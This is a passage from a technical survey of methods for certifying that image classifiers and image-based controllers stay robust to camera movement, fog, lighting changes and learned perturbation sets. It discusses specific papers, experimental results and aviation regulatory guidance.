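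Durand and colleagues also assume that the lens distortion is known and corrected, and that nothing comes between the camera and the surface as the viewpoint changes. The second assumption fails when a passing lorry or a branch covers part of a sign. Their formula allows all six pose parameters to vary together, but the experiments vary only one at a time. Separate certificates for yaw and pitch do not cover a camera that changes both at once.

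### What aviation regulators ask for

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes the evidence the agency expects for systems that assist or work with a human. It distinguishes stability from robustness. Stability concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and developers should verify it over the component's whole operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant for. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for computer vision, and its tests should include adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the domain. Developers should check both properties on the trained network and again on the converted version that runs in the aircraft.

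The concept paper calls formal methods promising for robustness but "limited to local evaluations". The runway results show this limitation, since each certificate covers small camera movements around one picture, while the domain would include every approach, distance and lighting condition in which the system may operate. These objectives don't set a minimum certified share or a range of camera angles, so a developer would have to justify both.

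When a proof fails, EASA also suggests using a solver to search for inputs that the network misclassifies and adding them to the training data. With a homography, the developer should first generate the picture for the camera angle that the solver returns. If the network labels that picture correctly, the reported failure may be only an artefact of the bounds.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is less specific. The agency expects developers to consider the range of operating conditions a system will meet over its lifetime, but it doesn't prescribe one type of evidence for all applications. It proposes extensive stress testing and says new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods. It also advises starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Durand and colleagues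 chose the runway classifier as an example of such a function.

The European requirements are still developing. EASA published the concept paper in March 2024 as a basis for later rules and said it was not definitive guidance. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists as next steps a proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025 and a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026.

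## Camera movement in a three-dimensional scene

Durand and colleagues can compute a moving camera's view from one photograph because every point in their scenes lies on a single plane. In a room or a street, depth varies. A camera that moves sideways by t shifts a point at depth Z by f·t/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 386 and the camera moves 5 centimetres to the right, an object 2.8 metres away shifts 6.9 pixels to the left, while a wall 3 metres behind it shifts only 3.3 pixels. The object therefore moves 3.6 pixels across the wall in the image, covering a strip of that width on one side and uncovering another on the other side.

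A moving camera can reveal background that an object was hiding, which is harder to handle than missing depth. A depth sensor could measure the depth Z of every pixel in the original photograph, but no formula can recover the colour of the hidden background from that photograph. Certificates for such scenes therefore start from a model of the whole scene and treat the image as a function of the camera pose.

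### MetaRoom: a room made of points

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset for this purpose called MetaRoom. It contains 20 objects, such as an apple, a laptop and a wine glass, each on a table in the middle of a simulated room. A point cloud stores each scene as coloured points 2.5 millimetres apart. The test set has six images per object, 120 in total, each 160 by 90 pixels. In these images, the camera is 2.8 metres from the room's centre and has the same focal length as in the example above. The training views differ from the test views by at least 15 degrees, so a network can't succeed by memorising the training views.

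To render the picture for a camera with rotation R and position t, the method converts each point P to the camera's coordinates, R⁻¹(P − t). It multiplies the first two coordinates by the focal length, divides them by the third, the depth, and rounds the results down to a whole pixel. If several points land in the same pixel, the nearest one sets the colour, so near objects hide far ones. The renderer doesn't interpolate, so as the camera moves, a pixel keeps its colour until a different point sets it, and then the colour changes abruptly.

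### Voting over camera poses

Camera motion smoothing, the 2022 method, classifies pictures from random camera poses and takes a vote, as TSS does with random brightness offsets. Camera movements compose exactly because each picture comes directly from the point cloud, not from an earlier picture. Moving 3 centimetres to the right and then another 2 gives the same picture as moving 5, without the interpolation error that arises when software rotates a photograph twice. Moving back also restores the original picture exactly. A certificate computed at the camera's current pose therefore also covers its intended pose if that pose is within the certified range.

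When the camera moves along or rotates about one axis, the certified range is given by the same formula as for brightness, where σ is the standard deviation of the random movement. In the tests, σ equals the range to be certified, so the correct label needs about 84% of the votes if all the other votes go to a single label.

A more general theorem covers camera travel combined with rotation about a fixed axis. Its proof assumes that the two add up, but after a camera turns, moving forward takes it in a new direction. The result still holds if the random travel has the same spread in all directions, because rotating such a distribution leaves it unchanged. The theorem also allows the spread to differ between directions, and the proof has a gap in that case. The gap doesn't affect the experiments, which vary one movement at a time.

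The table gives the results for ResNet-50 networks trained on randomly moved views. The attack tested 100 movements within the range and kept the worst.

| Movement | Range | Single network under attack | Vote on unaltered images | Vote under attack | Vote, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 77.5% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 63.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
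| Vertical | ±5 cm | 84.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 86.7% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 85.0% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 93.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

These movements are substantial, as a yaw of 2.5 degrees shifts the picture by about 17 pixels, a tenth of its width. Except for sideways travel, the certified share is within 5 percentage points of the share that withstood the attack, so a better proof could raise it only slightly. Without training on moved views, certified shares were 20 to 30 points lower.

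Each row uses a separate network trained for that movement, so no single network has all six certificates. Chance in training may also explain some of the differences between rows. The certificates use 1,000 random views per image and an error probability of 1%, which allows for about one unjustified certificate among the 120 images.

The vote requires an image from each randomly sampled pose, which is hard to get outside a simulation. A robot would have to store a point cloud of its surroundings and know its position in it, or move its camera many times before each decision.

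Hu and colleagues tested the vote, with ten random views per decision, on a real robot arm with a camera in its hand. The network had to recognise six coloured shapes from 114 test poses, and the attack tried ten movements of up to 1.25 centimetres or 2.5 degrees along each axis. The vote raised accuracy under attack on all six axes, for example from 78.1% to 81.6% for vertical travel. This is weak evidence that the vote helps, because the largest gain amounts to four of the 114 images and the smallest, for pitch, to less than one. The team computed no certificates for the robot.

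### Pixel noise instead of camera movement

A year later, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to move the camera for each decision. Its classifier takes a vote over copies of the received picture with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. As with TSS's certificates for rotation, certification requires running this vote at evenly spaced points along the range of camera movement, then proving that the result also holds for the pictures in between.

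The jumps in the rendered pictures make the gaps easy to bound. Let a and b be the pictures from two neighbouring camera positions. If the step between them is shorter than the shortest stretch over which any pixel shows a single point, each pixel changes at most once along the way. Every pixel of a picture x from somewhere in between then has either its value in a or its value in b. A difference between a and b therefore counts towards the distance from x to one of them but never to both:

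‖x − a‖² + ‖x − b‖² = ‖a − b‖².

So the nearer of the two pictures is at most ‖a − b‖/√2 from x. If the classifier gives the same label at every position, and the largest of these distances is below the smallest certified radius, it gives that label over the whole range.

For forward and backward travel of up to 10 millimetres, the proof used about 3,500 camera positions spaced 0.006 millimetres apart, while camera motion smoothing used 10,000 random views. The proof took 173 seconds per image, compared with 2,086 seconds for camera motion smoothing. For yaw of up to 0.25 degrees, the proof took 236 seconds per image, compared with 2,035 seconds.

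Certified accuracy fell too. The table compares three methods for forward and backward camera movement. All start from the same kind of base network, but the one in the last column adds a diffusion model that removes noise before classification.

| Range | Vote over camera poses | Vote over pixel noise | Vote over pixel noise, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 mm | 49.1% | 22.3% | 39.2% |
| ±20 mm | 47.5% | 19.2% | 30.0% |

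The certified accuracy of approximately 80% in the abstract is the ratio of 39.2% to 49.1%, not a share of images. The 2022 networks, trained for camera movement alone, reached 81.7% over a range ten times as wide. Much of the loss comes from the noise. In a test with stronger noise, the vote was correct on only 30.8% of the unaltered images. An attack over ±10 millimetres reduced this to 28.3%, and the proof covered 14.0%.

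The experiments also don't quite meet the theorem's condition. The shortest stretch can be extremely short, because a point may only graze the corner of a pixel. Hu and colleagues therefore chose a step size small enough for more than 99% of the pixels and averaged the number of positions over all images. In the remaining pixels, a third colour may appear between two positions, which the distance formula doesn't account for. The reported shares are thus estimates of what a strict application of the theorem would certify.

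Finding the right step size normally requires the full point cloud. A variant of the method needs only the points visible in one picture, which a depth camera can supply. It assumes that every hidden point stays behind some visible point at most δ pixels away in the picture. This cautious calculation raises the number of camera positions to about 5,900. The proof still requires a picture from each position, so a real camera would have to take one every 0.003 millimetres.

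A real sensor also averages the light that falls on each pixel, so pixel values change gradually from one colour to the next. The distance bound still holds if each pixel's value stays between its values in a and b, but that would need a separate proof. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their renderer may differ from real imaging and that they have not validated the method outside the simulation.

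### Limits for each pixel separately

Both voting methods give probabilistic certificates. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) presents a method that gives deterministic ones. The method bounds each pixel's value between linear functions of the camera's movement and passes these bounds to standard verifiers. The paper reports that this takes less computation than smoothing when the range of movement is small.

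A simpler version is one of the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the benchmark renders MetaRoom pictures of 32 by 56 pixels as the camera moves forward or yaws over a small range, and records the minimum and maximum of each pixel. The verifier must prove that the label stays the same for every image within these limits. The two networks have four and six layers, mostly convolutional, and assign one of 20 labels. Both classify the chosen pictures correctly at the starting pose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same task.

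Typical ranges are a hundredth of a millimetre of travel and 0.00025 degrees of yaw, ten thousand times smaller than the ranges that camera motion smoothing certified. With the dataset's field of view, a yaw of this size shifts the image by about 0.0006 pixels. Most pixels probably don't change, and a few switch from one point's colour to another's.

Limiting each pixel separately ignores the link between these jumps. Suppose 20 pixels each change colour once as the camera moves. They change in a fixed order, so the movement produces at most 21 different pictures. Separate limits allow each pixel to have its old or new colour regardless of the others, which gives 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and they also allow every mixture of the two colours. Wider movements change more pixels and loosen the enclosure further, which may be why the benchmark's ranges are so small.

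For a range this small, running the network on each distinct picture could give an exact answer, as VeriVis did for rotation. The benchmark is more useful as a test of verifiers than as evidence about robustness to camera movement. α,β-CROWN won both tracks of the 2026 competition, ahead of the verifier Vibecheck. The scoring gives equal credit for proving a property and for finding a valid counterexample, so a high score doesn't mean the networks are robust.

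### Scenes made of Gaussians

Point clouds produce abrupt jumps, which linear bounds fit badly. Gaussian splatting, a newer way of modelling scenes from photographs, gives smoother pictures. It represents a scene as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute bounds on every pixel in images of such a scene as the camera pose varies over a continuous range.

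The ordinary renderer works out a pixel in four steps:

1. It converts each Gaussian to the camera's coordinates.
2. It projects the Gaussian onto the image, where it becomes a soft, elliptical spot.
3. It computes the spot's effective opacity at the pixel, which is highest at the centre of the spot and falls off towards its edge.
4. It sorts the Gaussians by depth and blends their colours from front to back.

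The first two steps use continuous operations that CROWN can already bound. The other two needed new methods.

The third step requires the inverse of a matrix that describes the spot's shape. When the camera pose varies, so does the matrix, and the textbook formula for the inverse divides by a number that may come close to zero. The resulting bounds can become enormous. Li and colleagues instead expand the inverse around a fixed matrix, such as the one in the middle of the range, and bound the terms they leave out. The same idea works for a single number. If δ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, then

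1/(1 + δ) = 1 − δ + δ² + error,

and the error is never larger than 0.01. Extra terms tighten the bound further.

The fourth step is difficult because Gaussians at similar depths can swap order as the camera moves. Suppose a white Gaussian with opacity 0.3 and a black one with opacity 0.9 overlap on a black background. If the white one is in front, the pixel's brightness is 0.3. If it is behind, only a tenth of its light gets through, and the brightness is 0.03. A method that bounds the sorted list has to allow either colour and either opacity in the front position. Once it treats colour and opacity separately, it also allows a white Gaussian with opacity 0.9 there, which alone could contribute a brightness of 0.9.

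Li and colleagues avoid sorting by rewriting the share of light from Gaussian i that reaches the camera as

Tᵢ = Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · [dⱼ < dᵢ]),

where aⱼ is the effective opacity of Gaussian j, dⱼ is its depth, and the bracket equals 1 if j is in front of i and 0 otherwise. When the order is uncertain, the factor for j lies between 1 − aⱼ and 1. Each Gaussian keeps its own colour and opacity throughout. In the example, T for the white Gaussian lies between 0.1 and 1, so the pixel's brightness lies between 0.03 and 0.3, which is exactly the true range.

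AbstractSplat handles scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians and covers both translation and rotation of the camera. In one example, the camera views a toy bulldozer and moves 10 centimetres sideways. The program outputs two images, one with the lowest possible value of every pixel and one with the highest. An earlier method for scenes made of triangles could handle only translation, and AbstractSplat was 2 to 14 times as fast. The program computes images in tiles to save memory. To get tight bounds, it needs to regularise Gaussians whose shape matrices are close to non-invertible.

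Abstract rendering can treat the scene as uncertain, so its bounds may cover a set of scenes as well as a range of camera poses. *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes it as certifying how images vary when the camera and the scene change by specified amounts.

Abstract rendering supplies a set of pictures, which a verifier must then check to certify a classifier. A proof about a moving vehicle can also use this set when the vehicle's position is uncertain. If the verifier receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, as in the MetaRoom benchmark, it loses information about how the pixels vary together. Linear bounds in terms of the camera pose would preserve some of that information.

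### From the scene model to a real photograph

All of these proofs concern rendered pictures. A Gaussian scene is an estimate fitted to photographs, and it can be wrong where few photographs show a surface or where a surface looks different from different angles. Sound bounds on the rendering therefore don't guarantee anything about a real photograph from the same pose.

A bound on the rendering error would close this gap. If every value in the rendered picture were within e of the real one at every pose in the range, widening the pixel bounds by e in both directions would make them cover the real photographs. The network would then also have to tolerate any pattern of errors up to e, which is demanding even when e is small. At a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, even networks trained for certification have certificates for only about a third of CIFAR-10 images.

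Pixel-wise smoothing has its own margin for error because each vote certifies an ℓ2 ball around the rendered image, but that margin is also small. An error of 0.01 in every value of a MetaRoom image is an ℓ2 distance of 2.1. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 1.7, and part of that radius must cover the gaps between camera positions.

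QuantileGS, published in November 2026, estimates rendering errors statistically. Xu and colleagues leave the Gaussian scene unchanged and compare its renderings with real photographs. They measure the error at each pixel as the average absolute difference over the three colour channels. They give every Gaussian two extra numbers and blend these in the same way as colours. This predicts the median error at each pixel and a limit that 90% of errors should stay below.

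Such predictions are often too optimistic for new views, so a further step corrects them with photographs that played no part in the fitting. For each pixel in these photographs, the method computes

s = (actual error − predicted upper limit) / (predicted upper limit − predicted median).

The method sorts the scores and, for a target of 90%, picks one about nine tenths of the way up the list. With 99 pixels, this is the 90th smallest score. The method then raises each pixel's predicted limit by that score times the gap between the pixel's predicted median and predicted limit. If the score is 0.5, a pixel with a predicted median of 0.02 and a predicted limit of 0.05 receives a corrected limit of 0.065. A negative score would lower the limits. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set limits with a chosen success rate.

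The table gives the share of pixels in new test photographs whose error stayed within the limit. The target was 90%.

| Dataset | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| LLFF | 69.6% | 89.6% |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 80.1% | 92.1% |
| LF | 96.3% | 96.4% |

The correction brings LLFF and Mip-NeRF 360 close to the target, but the guarantee is much weaker than a robustness proof needs. It applies to a new pixel on average, not to each pixel or each view. In a 32 by 56 pixel picture, a 10% failure rate means about 179 pixels outside their limits, with no bound on how far outside they are. Because each limit applies to the average error over three colours, the error in one colour can also be three times the limit. Xu and colleagues mention other work with guarantees for whole views, but those cover only a stated fraction of the pixels in a view.

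A higher target would reduce failures. Based on a simple sum of the failure probabilities, keeping all 1,792 pixels within their limits with 99% probability requires a target of about 99.9994% per pixel. The correction would need at least 179,000 held-out pixels to reach that target. A few photographs contain that many, but the guarantee also requires the held-out and new pixels to be statistically interchangeable, and Xu and colleagues note that using separate views does not establish this. Even if the pixels were interchangeable, the result would cover one randomly chosen picture, not every pose in a continuous range.

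The held-out photographs also show the scene as it was when they were taken, so the error limits no longer apply if a chair moves or the light changes afterwards.

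## Fog, rain and changed illumination: formulas and sets learned from data

Weather can change every pixel of a picture while the camera and the scene stay still. Haze is the easiest case because it has a simple formula. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, mix each pixel x with a fixed haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for nothing but haze. Since x and C are constants, the pixel is linear in ε, and the image moves along a straight line, as it does with blur. Grey haze is a special case of the contrast and brightness changes discussed earlier, in which contrast falls by ε and brightness rises by εC.

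At ε = 1, every photograph turns into the same plain picture, so no useful classifier is robust over the whole range. Two of the classifiers that Paterson and colleagues trained on speed-limit signs classified this picture as one particular sign, so they seemed almost completely robust to haze on photographs of that sign.

DeepCert passes the formula to Marabou, a complete verifier, and searches for the smallest ε at which the label changes. The proofs cover only haze and four small ReLU networks, on 30 images from each of two datasets. The two sign classifiers were 82% and 85% accurate, and the two CIFAR-10 classifiers were below 50%. DeepCert tested only selected strengths for blur, contrast and the larger networks.

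On one CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, such a test overestimated the true limit about fivefold. The network's prediction changed to "automobile" at ε = 0.0723, returned to "truck" at 0.18, and changed to "bird" at 0.365. The test was a binary search that tried 0.5, then 0.25. Because the prediction at 0.25 was "truck", the search never checked lower values and reported 0.365. On the 30 sign images, the tests and the proofs agreed.

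### Fog that thickens with distance

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The standard formula for this is Koschmieder's, which *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) and *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, both use to add fog to clear pictures:

x′ = x·e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd)).

Here d is the distance to the object in the pixel, A is the fog's brightness, and β is its density. Visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, is about 3/β. A density of 0.01 per metre therefore means a visibility of 300 metres, the lower end of the range labelled heavy fog in the construction-site dataset.

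Rewriting the formula as x′ = A − (A − x)e^(−βd) makes its derivative with respect to β easy to read:

d(A − x)e^(−βd).

The sign of the derivative of a pixel's value with respect to fog density depends only on whether the pixel is darker or brighter than the fog. As the fog thickens, each pixel therefore moves only towards the fog's brightness A, so its lowest and highest values occur at the two ends of the density range. The curve of pixel value against density also bends in only one direction, so a chord and a tangent give sound linear bounds, as they do for gamma correction.

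With A = 0.8, raising β from 0 to 0.01 brightens a near pixel at 20 metres from 0.2 to 0.309 and a far pixel at 100 metres from 0.3 to 0.616. If the network's label depends on the far pixel being brighter, separate intervals can't prove that it stays brighter, because they allow a far value of 0.3 alongside a near value of 0.309. Linear bounds in β can prove it. The chord shows that the far pixel is at least 0.3 + 31.6β, and the tangent at zero shows that the near pixel is at most 0.2 + 12β, so the difference is never below 0.1.

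A certificate for uniform haze does not cover fog. In the same example, uniform haze multiplies the difference between the two pixels by 1 − ε, so the difference cannot exceed its original 0.1, while fog raises it to 0.307.

The bounds require the distance d, or a range containing it, for every pixel. The formula depends on β and d only through their product, so overestimating the upper limit on d just widens the interval. FogDrive takes exact distances from the simulator, while the construction-site dataset estimates them with a neural network. Some estimators return only relative depth, in which case β loses its physical meaning. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) notes that one project with measured depth uses densities up to 0.02 and another with estimated depth uses 2 to 4, mostly because the depth scales differ. *Estimating Fog Parameters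 from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) points out that the formula describes the light that reaches the camera, but almost all work applies it directly to stored pixel values.

Fog made with a formula can look like a simulator's fog but affect a network differently. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried Koschmieder's formula on networks that steer a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The formula reproduced the simulator's own fog fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the road area. But the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so the team dropped the formula.

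### Blending clear and foggy renderings

Ghalan and colleagues instead render each view twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. The set to certify is the straight line between the two pictures,

x(s) = clear + s·(changed − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

They cut the range of s into 16 pieces and use CROWN to bound how far the steering can deviate from its value on the clear picture. A certificate requires the average steering deviation along the route to stay within 0.84 degrees, even if s takes a different value at every position. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The table compares the proofs with simulated drives at full strength.

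| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
| City road, clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| City road, all conditions | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

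All five certified cases stayed in their lane. The team used highway drives to set the steering limit, which weakens the highway agreement as evidence, although the verdicts hold for a fairly wide range of limits. On the city road, the two cases that drove well without a certificate do violate the stated property. The team found a fog strength for each position that together push the average over the limit, but the fog would have to thicken and thin between positions about 14 metres apart.

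The city-road network trained only on clear pictures had a larger average deviation in fog of intermediate strength (101% of the limit at s = 0.41) than in full fog (69%). In low sun, the average was 187% at s = 0.60 and 37% at full strength. The failed drives took place at full strength, where the average was within the limit, so the higher deviation at intermediate strengths can't explain them, although Ghalan and colleagues say it does. A more likely reason is that the average doesn't show local errors. For example, a deviation of ten times the limit on a tenth of the route, and none elsewhere, would just pass. That deviation would last about 20 seconds, while the limit assumes that an error lasts 1.85 seconds.

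A blend also differs slightly from thinner fog. In the two-pixel example, a half-strength blend gives 0.254 for the near pixel and 0.458 for the far one. Real fog that brings the near pixel to 0.254 brings the far one to 0.489.

### Rain, snow, wet lenses and moving shadows

Koschmieder's formula treats fog as evenly spread. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* states that the formula does not apply to rain and snow, because drops and flakes vary from place to place and from moment to moment. Describing a single streak of rain takes at least five numbers (two for position and one each for length, angle and opacity), so a hundred streaks take at least 500. Splitting the range of each of 500 numbers in half gives 2⁵⁰⁰ boxes to check.

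Pixel bounds don't help either, because if a white streak may fall anywhere, every pixel may be white, and the enclosure then contains a completely white picture. Blending a dry picture with a rainy one changes how visible the streaks are but doesn't move them. Ghalan and colleagues left rain out because CARLA renders it with a random element that changes over time.

A drop on the lens bends light from the scene behind it, so its effect depends on its shape, focus and position. Paterson and colleagues left this case to future work. Shadows follow simple physics, but their outlines depend on the sun and on objects that may be outside the picture. When a shadow's edge passes over a pixel, the pixel's value drops abruptly, much as pixel values jump when a camera moves past a point cloud. None of these effects has an agreed formula with a few parameters whose ranges a verifier could split.

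### Learning the set from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, replace the formula with a generator, a neural network trained on pairs of pictures that show the same thing before and after a change. Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three components:

- An encoder sees both pictures and summarises the change in a list of numbers, the latent code.
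- A second network sees only the original and predicts which codes are likely for it, as a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x).
- The generator g receives the original and a code, and tries to reproduce the changed picture.

Training rewards accurate reproduction and keeps the encoder's codes close to the predicted ones. The learned set for a picture x is then everything the generator produces from a ball of codes:

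S(x) = { g(μ(x) + u·σ(x), x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }.

The radius ε is the smallest that holds the codes of all pairs in a held-out sample.

Wong and Kolter certify a classifier by applying randomized smoothing to the code u instead of the pixels. They generate images from random values of u and have the classifier vote on them. The usual formula converts the winning class's share of the votes into a certified radius in the space of codes.

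Wong and Kolter's radius has the same gap as the first method that voted over random rotations, which left out interpolation error. A deployed system applies the generator to a picture that is already foggy, and nothing ensures that applying the generator twice gives the same picture as applying it once with the combined code. GSmooth adds extra noise to cover this mismatch, but Wong and Kolter's radius doesn't account for it.

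The CIFAR-10 experiments used 12 standard corruptions, including fog, frost, snow and several kinds of blur, all generated in software at the highest severity. The learned set has a radius of 28. The table gives the results for three strengths of random noise in the latent code.

| Noise in the code | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
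|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% figure exactly matches that network's accuracy on unaltered images and may be a copying error. The three radii contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images, but the codes differ by type of corruption. A radius of 5 includes defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but not fog, frost or snow. The largest radius with any certificates is 3.9, so none of these certificates covers weather.

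The zeros in the last column are partly a result of the set-up. Wong and Kolter chose each noise strength so that only a unanimous vote of 10,000 generated pictures could reach one of the three radii. Stronger noise could certify more, but it produces codes unlike those seen in training. They give the typical length of a random code as about 23 for the strongest noise, but with roughly 500 numbers per code, that is the length for noise of strength 1. At the strongest setting, 3.19, the length would be about 71, far outside the learned set.

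The lighting experiment gave more direct evidence because its image pairs were real photographs. It used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings, and the task was to label the material of every pixel, such as fabric or plastic. The voting network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting, while a network trained on the varied photographs without voting reached 45.2%. Within a radius that contains half of the lighting changes, 12.4% of pixels had a certificate for the correct label.

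### Proofs along a line of latent codes

A generator can also be part of a deterministic certificate. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a portrait and its mirror image, then join the two codes with a straight line. Decoding the points on this line gives portraits of the same head at intermediate angles.

These portraits trace a sharply bent curve in pixel space. As with hue shifts, a single pass with linear bounds would also have to cover their weighted averages, and the average of the two ends superimposes two views of a head facing opposite ways. Mirman and colleagues avoid such averages by following the curve itself. A ReLU network is linear between the points where a neuron switches on or off, so it turns a line into a chain of straight segments. The number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, so their method, ApproxLine,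 replaces runs of short segments with boxes.

For one portrait, it proved that a detector's output stays the same for 32 of 40 attributes along the whole line. Where an output changes, the method can bound the share of the line on which the original output holds. As a moustache gradually appears on a face, for example, the "no beard" output holds for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. These bounds are deterministic because they come from adding up the segments rather than from sampling. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021), calls the verifier GenProve.

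The proof has to pass through the generator as well as the classifier, which limits the size of both. A weak generator can also make the result misleading, because if it can't draw glasses, the classifier will appear robust to them. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) therefore removes the generator from the proof. Hanspal and Lomuscio split the classifier in two and attach an invertible encoder to the output of the first part. They define the line in the encoder's latent space, map it back to the classifier's features, and verify only the second part of the classifier. The table gives their results for 100 head turns and one face classifier.

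| What the proof passes through | Layers of neurons with activations | Proved | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator and whole classifier | 8 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Large generator and whole classifier | 11 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Inverted encoder (32 numbers) and end of classifier | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverted encoder (392 numbers) and end of classifier | 4 | 91 | 9 | 0 |

The 99 proofs took 0.4 seconds each on average, but they establish little about turning heads. If everything after the split were linear, equal labels at the two ends would guarantee the same label everywhere in between, regardless of how the classifier labeled a half-turned head. The problem is close to that case because only one layer of activations remains after the split. The first part of the classifier never processes the intermediate views, so the proof relies on their features lying near the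 line between the features of the two end views.

Other work uses the same kind of set. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) treats image changes as directions in a generator's latent space. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) verifies classifiers over the codes of a conditional autoencoder. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies latent sets to driving.

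### Whether the learned set contains the real pictures

By itself, a certificate for a learned set applies to a real foggy photograph only if some code in the certified range reproduces that photograph exactly. If the nearest generated picture is a distance δ away, the classifier must also tolerate every pixel change up to size δ. The certificate does not cover photographs further away, so the classifier may misclassify them.

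Wong and Kolter measure this coverage by searching the ball of codes for the picture closest to each real one in the test set. They also prove that a well-trained autoencoder has a close match in the ball. The remaining error is small to the eye but large for a verifier. The average squared difference per pixel value is 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 in each value, or an ℓ2 distance of 3.9 for a CIFAR-10 image. The 0.07 is more than twice 8/255, a radius at which norm-ball certificates are already scarce. The reported error is also an average, whereas a proof for every picture needs the maximum.

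Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that a latent set may omit real variations and include unreal ones, and that their method doesn't solve this. As a check, they render intermediate views of an object, encode them, and measure how far the codes lie from the line. The distances were mostly well below those for an untrained latent space, though not zero. They also decoded the failures that the verifier found. Only 34% of the decoded faces fooled the classifier, compared with 85% of the traffic signs. A local search from these failures found a valid failure nearby in nearly every case.

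Types of change that the generator was not trained on are also a risk. Wong and Kolter tested Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. With the strongest noise in the code, accuracy was 65.0% on these, compared with 84.7% on the corruptions used in training.

One could test coverage directly with new pairs of photographs. If 300 randomly chosen new pairs all fell within the set, one could say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of such changes. Such pairs are easy to collect for indoor lighting because a fixed camera can take both pictures within seconds. Weather takes hours to change, and by then the sun and the traffic have moved. ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes, pairs each picture taken in bad weather with a clear view of the same place. Ghalan and colleagues could not use it because the two pictures come from separate drives and so also differ in viewpoint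 and in what is on the road. A generator trained on such pairs would learn those differences as part of the weather.

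## Controllers that act on images: from one frame to a trajectory

When a controller acts on camera images, each action moves the robot or vehicle and so changes the next image it receives. A certificate for a single image limits how much the action can change when that image changes, but safety requirements usually concern the whole run, for example that a car never touches the obstacle ahead.

Take a system whose state is a single number x, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, and which follows

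x′ = 1.1x + u,

where u is the controller's action and x′ is the state one step later. Without any action, the distance grows by 10% per step. Suppose that certificates cover every picture recorded on an undisturbed run and guarantee that a change in lighting alters the action by at most 0.02. Each error grows by 10% per step after it occurs, so errors in the same direction can add up over 20 steps to

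0.02 · (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹⁹) = 0.02 · (1.1²⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 1.15.

That is 57 times the error in a single action.

This calculation assumes the controller otherwise repeats the actions of the undisturbed run. A good controller would steer back. If its action is −0.6x plus the error, the deviation halves at each step before the new error arrives, and it never exceeds 0.04. But the certificates can't establish this, because they only cover altered versions of the recorded pictures. Once the vehicle leaves its recorded path, the camera takes pictures that no certificate covers, and the controller's response to them could increase the deviation. A proof of safety over time therefore has to cover the pictures from every state the system may reach.

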